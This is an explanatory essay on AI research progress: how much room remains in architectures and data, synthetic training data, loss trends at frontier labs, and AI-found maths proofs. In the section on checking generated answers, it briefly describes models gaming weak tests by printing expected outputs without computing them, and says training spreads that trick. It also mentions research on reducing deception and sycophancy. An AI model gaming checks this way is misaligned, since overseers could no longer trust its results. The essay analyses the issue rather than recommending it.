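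*You Could've Invented Transformers*, on the website Gwern.net, proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the transformer in logical steps. The tutorial would start from n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences.

A gap of two years is probably a little too long. Researchers were using attention for translation in 2014, but residual connections in their modern form appeared in December 2015, and layer normalisation, another standard part of the Transformer, in July 2016. Both had rough substitutes, so an early version was possible, but a gap of one year is easier to defend.

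The bigger weakness of Douglas's example is that it relies on hindsight. Anyone who reconstructs the Transformer today knows which parts to pick. A researcher in 2015 had many other promising parts to choose from, such as external memories that a network could read from and write to, and most of them didn't lead to anything like today's language models. The example shows that one excellent combination went unused for a while, but not how many useless ones a researcher would have had to try before finding it.

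Far more people are looking now, with billions of dollars at stake. They may already have found the easy combinations, at least inside companies that don't publish their results, but small ones still appear in public research. *Research Blog*, a Stanford-hosted page covering 2025 and 2026, describes a method called KERN that changes the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which decides which parameters to use for each token. The standard router is equivalent to a form of kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s, and KERN replaces it with a better version without requiring more compute. This is the kind of link to a neighbouring field that Patel describes, although it improves only one component of the model.

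### What researchers expect

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to an age of research with much bigger computers. Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that Sutskever was right but early. Coding agents now do so much of the engineering that a good idea could soon matter more than good execution. But Lambert expects that easier experiments won't make models dramatically different in nature.

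Three other researchers discussed the question in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an episode subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling". Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have arrived by 2036, so they were explaining how progress might disappoint, not predicting that it would.

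Beren Millidge thought it unlikely that models would become extremely good at anything people turn into a benchmark or an environment without ever generalising much further, because RL already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month. The models' weak judgement and trouble checking their own work hold research back even when the models write far more code than a person.

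Only Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, gave an answer about how many ideas are left. He thinks this depends on how far today's recipe, a Transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is far, there is a lot left to discover, but adjusting the current recipe might never produce that learner. If it is close, even millions of brilliant automated researchers would soon run out of things to improve.

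OpenAI appears to be betting that much better architectures are still undiscovered. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a group of students that there is probably another architecture that would be as big a gain as the Transformer was over LSTMs, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. In June 2026 the company hired Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to lead its architecture research. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Google had brought Shazeer back less than two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion.

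People who run AI companies need investors to expect more progress, so their optimism is weak evidence by itself. An expensive hire is slightly better evidence, since the company loses money if it is wrong, but the hire only shows what OpenAI believes.

### How well do AI systems search for ideas?

If the remaining ideas are mostly combinations of known techniques, AI systems might find them through persistent trial and error, with no new real-world data. Two recent results give very different impressions of how well AI systems can do this.

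In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

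The most likely explanation is the scoring. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could measure, so an agent could try something, see its score and try again. Many of Epoch's tasks give no such feedback, and without it a model has little reason to drop its first idea. Patel credits AI systems with incredible persistence, but some of that persistence may come from the setup around the model. Comparing the agents' best methods with people's ideas may also give the agents some advantage because they can try more things.

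Giving agents a score to optimize isn't enough to make them original, though, as Prime Intellect's agents showed in the NanoGPT speedrun. Chan and colleagues describe a more encouraging case, an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

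The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields in mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies can manage without this kind of originality, because they mainly want to know what makes training cheaper or models smarter, and deep learning has advanced a lot without much new theory.

That reply is convincing for our 19,600 triples, where every candidate is already listed and each test produces a number, but less so for a direction in which researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. For example, someone has to decide how to score how well a model "learns on the job" before a thousand agents can work on improving it, and choosing a good score is itself a research idea.

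Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. They could test triples in parallel, but developing an architecture over several rounds is harder to divide because each experiment depends on the last.

### What data do new ideas need?

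Researchers have many broad directions to work on, though nobody can count the ideas within them. Some directions need no new data, while others eventually need people or physical equipment. Testing whether an idea is worth pursuing often takes far fewer resources than convincing a sceptic.

| Direction | What researchers are looking for | Data for a first test | Data for a convincing test |
|---|---|---|---|
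| Architectures | A network that makes better use of memory or compute than the Transformer | None new | None new |
| Optimisers | A faster or more stable way to adjust a model's parameters | None new | None new |
| Sample efficiency | A way to learn the same skill from less data | None new | None new, for skills that existing data covers |
| Continual learning | A model that keeps learning after release without forgetting what it knew | None new | From people |
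| RL on long tasks | A way to learn from projects that take days or weeks | Machine-made | Machine-made if a program can score the result, otherwise from people |
| World models | A model that predicts how its surroundings will change, including after an action | None new, or machine-made | From the physical world |
| Robot control | A way to turn sensor readings into useful movement | Machine-made | From the physical world |

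Architecture research still has obvious problems to work on. According to a Google DeepMind paper cited by Huxiu, Transformers are bad at keeping track of a situation that keeps changing. A model can look back over a long text, but this is more like searching old notes than updating a memory. Researchers can test a fix on existing stories or computer programs, or on generated puzzles in which objects keep moving between boxes.

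It is harder to say whether research on continual learning needs new real-world data. For a first test, researchers could train a model on old news articles in date order and check whether it still remembers the early ones. But the skill employers want is closer to what a new employee does in the first six months, picking up a company's habits and learning from corrections. Few public datasets record that from start to finish. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models are less productive at work because they lack this ability to learn. A test that leaves out the workplace would therefore miss much of what makes continual learning useful.

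World models have a similar gap. There are enormous amounts of video online, and a model can learn from it that dropped glasses tend to break. But most video doesn't record the action behind each movement, such as how hard someone gripped the glass. Simulators and video games do record every action, so they are useful for early tests, but their physics is simplified. Testing whether the predictions hold for real objects requires physical experiments.

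Even the "none new" entries depend on the old tests still working. A benchmark can't show whether a new method is better once models answer nearly every question correctly, and writing harder questions may take experts. This is less of a problem for architecture and optimiser research than for most other research, because pretraining loss on existing text can keep falling long after a multiple-choice test has become too easy.

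Sample efficiency is unusually easy to study because researchers can create a data shortage themselves. They take an existing dataset, hide nine tenths of it and see which method learns most from the rest. A shortage of real-world data would therefore barely slow this research, which is also the direction that would do most to relieve the shortage. However, a method that needs only a tenth of the text may still need more than a tenth of the robot recordings, and researchers would need a robot to test this.

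## Can models keep improving on the text that already exists?

Researchers expected text to run short because of a rule about how much text a model should be trained on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. They found that as the budget grows, it is best to increase model size and the amount of text at the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

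Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute. With a hundred times more compute, it is only about ten times larger. For GPT-3's compute of about 3 × 10²³ operations, the optimum under this rule is 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The real GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With 10,000 times more compute, the optimal amount of text would be 100 trillion tokens.

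The amount of text people write grows much more slowly than training sets do. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate accounts for low-quality text and for training on good text several times. If training sets kept growing at their past rate, models would use up the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

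In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later pushed the date back, largely because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be about as useful as books and papers, and because models could learn from several passes over the same text. Ilya Sutskever was more pessimistic. He told a large machine-learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end, since "we have but one internet."

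The forecast's range begins in 2026, and the training sets that developers have disclosed are still well below 300 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion in 2025, some of it synthetic. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra used more than 10 trillion, so its training set could be much closer to the limit than those of the open developers.

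Existing text has also become harder to use. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, website owners had told crawlers to keep out of more than a quarter of the best-maintained sources in C4, a popular web dataset.

A developer that filters strictly may already have run out of text. If Mohri and colleagues' strictest filter kept the same share of a full archive of 240 trillion tokens as it did of their sample, about 5 trillion tokens would remain, a third of what the K2 Team used.

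### Reading the same text again

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs and models with up to 9 billion parameters. Suppose a developer has U tokens of distinct text and repeats them R times after the first pass. The team's formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

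D′ = U + 15.4 · U · (1 − e^(−R/15.4)).

| Total passes over the text | Fresh text it is worth, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is therefore nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but after about 40 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing. If the formula holds for very large models, four passes over those 5 trillion strictly filtered tokens would be as useful as one pass over nearly 19 trillion.

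Repetition also affects how strict a filter should be. A developer with a small, clean dataset has to train the model repeatedly on the same pages instead of on worse pages it hasn't seen. This may explain why Mohri and colleagues' larger models eventually did better on the unfiltered sample. Developers are still far from the scale at which this would happen with a full archive, but much of the text they discard today could become useful at that scale, so the supply is larger than a count of good pages would suggest.

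### Spending more compute on the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues used fairly ordinary training settings. What would happen if a developer had a fixed amount of text but unlimited compute, and could change the training recipe?

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, tested whether models can keep improving on a fixed amount of text, starting with only 200 million tokens from the web. With the usual settings, more passes over the text and larger models lowered the loss at first, then raised it. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

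Their first fix was stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps pushing it away from zero. The best setting was about 30 times stronger than standard practice. With it, the loss fell smoothly as models grew, towards a limit of about 3.43.

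Their second fix was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. The models make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels out some of the errors. Ensembles of models with 300 million parameters had a limit of about 3.34. Increasing both the size and number of models lowered the limit to about 3.17. The team estimates that its starting recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

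The limits are extrapolations, because nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models. But a single model of practical size, trained to imitate an ensemble eight times larger, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The methods also worked on the more realistic task of continuing to train an existing model on maths text, where they were 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued training.

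Q Labs, a small research company, turned the same question into a public contest in 2026. In NanoGPT Slowrun, which reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss. In the unlimited track, compute is unrestricted. Within weeks, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched the loss a standard model would reach with about a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. As in the Stanford work, the gain relied on very strong weight decay and on ensembles.

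The compute-optimal rule suggests a model of only 5 million parameters for 100 million tokens, so the winning ensemble was 3,600 times larger than the rule suggests. A developer with 10 trillion tokens would need 1.8 quadrillion parameters to exceed the rule by the same factor. Millidge estimates that the largest current models have about 10 trillion. Frontier developers could therefore achieve only a small part of this gain, and the size of that part is unknown.

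A third approach is to change what the model predicts. Language models normally predict the next token from those before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage. Different tokens are hidden each time, so every pass over a document is a slightly different exercise. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that such models could make up to about 100 passes before repeated text became clearly worse than fresh text, compared with about four for models trained to predict the next token.

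Zitian Gao and colleagues found in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) that most of the benefit of diffusion models came from randomly hiding parts of the input, so the new objective itself may not be what matters. They got similar gains from weight decay and from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All of these methods make memorising harder, so their benefits probably overlap, and a fivefold gain from one should not be multiplied by a fivefold gain from another.

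If developers managed a fivefold gain at full scale, it would be like having five times more text, which supports 25 times more compute under the compute-optimal rule. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that rate, the gain would last about two years, which is a useful delay but doesn't remove the limit. It would last longer if training runs keep growing as slowly as they have recently.

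The gain may matter more in fields where data are scarce from the start. A developer with 200 million tokens of notes on a rare kind of engineering can easily afford a model far too big for that amount of text. The Stanford group's maths result also suggests that these methods are useful for such a dataset when the model has already been trained on web text.

### Has progress in pretraining slowed down?

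All these experiments are small. The best public evidence about frontier models comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

The figures are log-perplexities, another name for pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a researcher calculates log-perplexity by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The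 typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. METR's estimates of the speedup range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

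One possible explanation is that research got faster, perhaps because AI systems now do more of it. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects AI to contribute to them.

A less exciting explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and spare compute at about the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

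The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If OpenAI was storing up improvements, the average over the whole period is more informative than either trend line. That average is a fall of about 0.06 a year, from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years, which is well under half the rate after the break.

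Catching up on a backlog explains a sudden break more naturally than a gradual speed-up in research does. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone, but it should continue if research has become permanently faster.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for that. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a switch to longer ones would hide some of the earlier progress. That switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

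Ord's other criticism is that OpenAI measured loss only on code, and newer models train on more code. A steeper fall in loss might then reflect the extra code instead of better learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and the main result barely changed with the choice of text. This makes the criticism less worrying, but Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models.

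### Loss and ability can come apart

METR found no matching break in two broad capability indexes, Epoch AI's and its own, although one would expect a break if pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this could be because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and gave the note less review than its usual reports.

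There is good evidence that models can improve without a lower pretraining loss. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect that gain because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

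Progress at OpenAI may therefore have had two phases. In 2024 and 2025 most of it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the loss was nearly flat. In 2026 pretraining contributed more. An index that counts both kinds of gain could rise at a fairly steady rate throughout, which is roughly what METR saw.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, Techkoll reports, is that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

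METR reads Anthropic's curve as showing that loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than at OpenAI, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The companies used different test data, so the curves don't show whose models predict text better. But their shapes give some support to gw, since a company with no backlog should show a smaller break in its trend.

To estimate how much progress doesn't depend on loss, Ivanov fitted a model that predicts capability from a base model's loss and the finished model's release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction of text. This half might continue if text ran out and the loss stopped falling. But the estimate rests on a correlation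 across 19 models, and reinforcement learning needs environments and tasks, which have their own supply problems.

### What the loss curves say about data

The curves show that a shortage of text had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026. If gw is right, engineering problems caused the disappointing years before then, which many people took as a sign that developers had hit a "data wall".

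The two companies' curves can't show that models improved on the same text, because neither company has said how much data each model on its curve used. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could have bought private archives, collected more conversations from its users, generated synthetic text or improved its filters. Any of these could lower the loss, and so could a bigger model or a better learning algorithm.

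Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger training runs from everything else. To learn about data, we would also need to know how many distinct human-written tokens were used to train the model at each point. If the loss kept falling while that number stayed constant, that would be strong evidence that existing text is enough for now. Companies have commercial reasons to keep both compute and token counts secret.

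Code is also a favourable test of progress, because programmers have put a great deal of it online, and developers can generate more and check that it runs. Progress might be slower on a fixed set of unpublished medical notes or local news. Ivanov's results suggest that performance on different kinds of text usually changes together, but the correlations were weaker for some individual datasets than for the three mixtures.

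### How much less text do people need?

People seem to need far less text than any of these models. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel compared the roughly 200 million tokens a person takes in over a lifetime with the trillions used to train a model. A person who heard or read 20,000 words a day would reach 200 million tokens in about 20 years. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 75,000 times that number.

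If this gap reflects a difference in how well people and models learn, existing text could last almost indefinitely. A learner that needed 200 million tokens for each field would find enough on the web for a great many fields. The gains from the fixed-data experiments would also look small. The Stanford group also used 200 million tokens, and its best recipe did as well as an ordinary one with about a billion. On a logarithmic scale, that fivefold gain covers only about a seventh of the 75,000-fold gap.

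Charlie O'Neill replied that Patel's comparison measures the wrong thing. His objection has considerable merit because the two learners start from different places, take in different kinds of information and end up with different knowledge.

A baby's brain is the product of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. The human genome is too small to contain many facts about the world, but it could easily contain a good learning algorithm and some useful expectations. Babies also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is comparable with all the text in a very large pretraining run, so the gap between children and models nearly disappears if one counts bytes instead of tokens. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so visual data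 can't be the main reason that people need so little text.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that models end up with much broader knowledge than people. Nobody who has read 200 million tokens can answer questions about Portuguese tax law, organic chemistry and the history of Mongolia in 50 languages. Much of a model's training text goes toward this breadth, so it would be unfair to count all of it as text the model needed to learn to reason.

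The usual measure of pretraining, next-token prediction loss, also rewards a skill that people are bad at. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at a next-token guessing game than even quite small language models. Measured by loss, an educated adult would look like a poor learner, yet people are more efficient than models at acquiring skills such as planning and noticing their own mistakes. Patel presumably cares about those skills, but the fixed-data experiments mostly measure loss. A method that cuts the text needed for a given loss tenfold might do much less for those skills, or much more.

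A fairer comparison would give an educated adult and a trained model the same new material and then test both. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues did something like this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Tanzer learned it from a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, and the team gave models the same materials. Tanzer scored 51.6 out of 100 for translation into English, and the best model scored 44.7. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached a similar level to the human learner.

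After pretraining, the gap for a new skill can be small, at least when the skill is close to what the model already does. But in a follow-up, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated examples and hardly any from its explanations of grammar, which a human student would use. The models also had the book in their context during the test. Tanzer could go on to learn more Kalamang the next week, but a model that starts a new conversation without the book loses what it gained from it.

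## Can AI systems make their own training data?

Developers who are short of text can have a model write more. A model can't learn new facts about a subject from its own essays, but a learner can know the rules of something without having worked out everything that follows from them. For example, most adults can multiply two ten-digit numbers with enough paper, and the answer will often be one that nobody has written down before. A computer can produce billions of such examples without anyone collecting data. It therefore helps to ask where the new information in any kind of synthetic data comes from.

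### Rewriting existing text

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite documents that people wrote and then train another model on the new versions. The K2 Team made much of its synthetic text this way. Rewriting adds no new information about the world except what the rewriting model already knew. It helps because it states the same fact in many different wordings, which current models need far more than people do.

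Zitong Yang and colleagues measured this benefit in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). They took 265 articles and stories, totaling about 1.3 million tokens, and had a version of GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about the relationships between the people and things in them. Training a small Llama model on this new text raised its score on questions about the originals, which it could not consult, from about 39% to 56%. This gain was about 80% as large as the gain from letting the model look passages up. GPT-4 may have added some information that wasn't in the originals, but the questions were about details of particular texts, so most of the gain probably came from the original 1.3 million tokens.

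### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), a well-known paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, suggested that training on synthetic text could be dangerous. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset alone, and repeated the process. Rare content disappears first because a finite sample misses some of it, and each model adds its own errors. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

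However, the damage was minor when the team kept 10% of the original data in each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained why in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which each generation learns from noisy data produced by the one before. If new data replaces the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds the new, the error is at most about

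1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large with replacement and 1.63 times as large with accumulation. The team saw the same pattern in small language models. Developers have no reason to delete the web, so collapse in its extreme form is unlikely.

That doesn't settle how much human text a developer can replace. The best measurements are in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewritten web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary text. Models trained only on textbook-style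 material that a model wrote mostly from its own knowledge did clearly worse.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reported similar gains from a mixture in *BeyondWeb* (2025), with training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. Davidson likewise wrote for Forethought in September 2026 that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text. The K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens suggest that developers find such text worth paying for, but rewriting mostly helps them get more use out of existing text and can't supply a skill that the original lacks.

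### Generating answers and checking them

To add information that the original text lacks, developers have a model attempt each problem many times, run a checking program on every attempt, and train on the ones that pass. The new information comes from the check, because the model could not reliably identify the correct attempts on its own.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems and a model that gets each one right on 5% of its attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the developer can expect correct solutions to about 994 problems. But an average success rate of 5% could also come from a model that always solves 50 of the problems and never solves the other 950, and extra attempts would then produce nothing new. Real models fall between these two cases.

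Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of the 100,000 attempts, 5,000 are right and 95,000 are wrong, so 950 wrong answers end up in the training set.

| Success rate per attempt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of the training set that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
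| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 91% |

If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts and the checker accepts a fraction e of the wrong answers, the fraction of the training set that is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) · e).

When the model's chance of answering a problem correctly falls to about the checker's error rate, half of the examples that pass the checker are wrong. The checker's error rate therefore limits how hard a problem can be before the model is learning mostly from mistakes. More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

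A second checker with an independent 1% error rate would cut the 950 wrong answers to about 10. But two checkers often make the same mistakes. A weak set of tests will always pass a program that prints the expected outputs without computing them, and training then makes the trick more common.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. The training had mostly made rare successes common. This is still useful because a model that reliably solves today's hard problems has a better chance of occasionally solving harder ones. But Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) found that much longer training let a model solve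 some problems that the original failed on every attempt.

### Self-play and problems that models set themselves

DeepMind's AlphaZero produced all of its own training data and, unlike Deep Blue, used no grandmaster games. Its network started by playing chess at random. Before each move, a search procedure tried hundreds of continuations and picked a move that was usually better than the network's first choice. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the result of the game, and the improved network made the next search better. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours.

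In self-play, the new information comes from the rules of the game, which always determine the winner correctly. The difficulty also stays about right, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the system.

AlphaZero's search uses extra calculation to produce better examples than the model gives at once. In AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system for Go, DeepMind found that the network alone had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055, but reached 5,185 with search. A language model can similarly reason at length, compare several drafts and keep the best, and the next model can learn to give that answer directly. The only new information comes from the extra calculation, so the method works only if longer reasoning improves the answer. When a model writes an essay, nothing corrects its mistakes the way the result of a game corrects a faulty search in Go.

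In most fields, someone also has to set the problems. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started with about a million human-written problems and used a language model to turn them into 80 million formal statements.

*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had one model both set and solve small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output. Running the program gives the correct answer. The reward for setting a puzzle is one minus the fraction of attempts that solve it, or zero if none do, so the reward is highest for puzzles that the model solves only occasionally. The trained model did slightly better on coding and maths tests than models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. However, its training started from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

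Training on self-made problems also depends on how the answers are checked. *R-Zero* (Chengsong Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on maths problems it set itself and treated its most common answer to each as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case for AI-generated training data because software can check proofs reliably. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

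AI systems can solve research problems whose answers aren't online. Eleven mathematicians tested this with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their unpublished work. An internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

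The agents generated a lot of useful material for each other. About 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and share them with the others. This material was synthetic data only in a loose sense, because the agents read it as part of their instructions rather than training on it.

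But the basic approach came from existing human data, in the form of published mathematics. Both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two mathematicians had combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their version needed an irregular outside force, and the agents made the approach work with a smooth one, as the prize problem requires.

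Newer human data may have helped too. The rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and put their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem and that the two teams' proofs differ significantly. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI also began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and knowing that a problem can be solved is useful information.

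A month later, OpenAI published results that leaked drafts can't explain. It had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average compute used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

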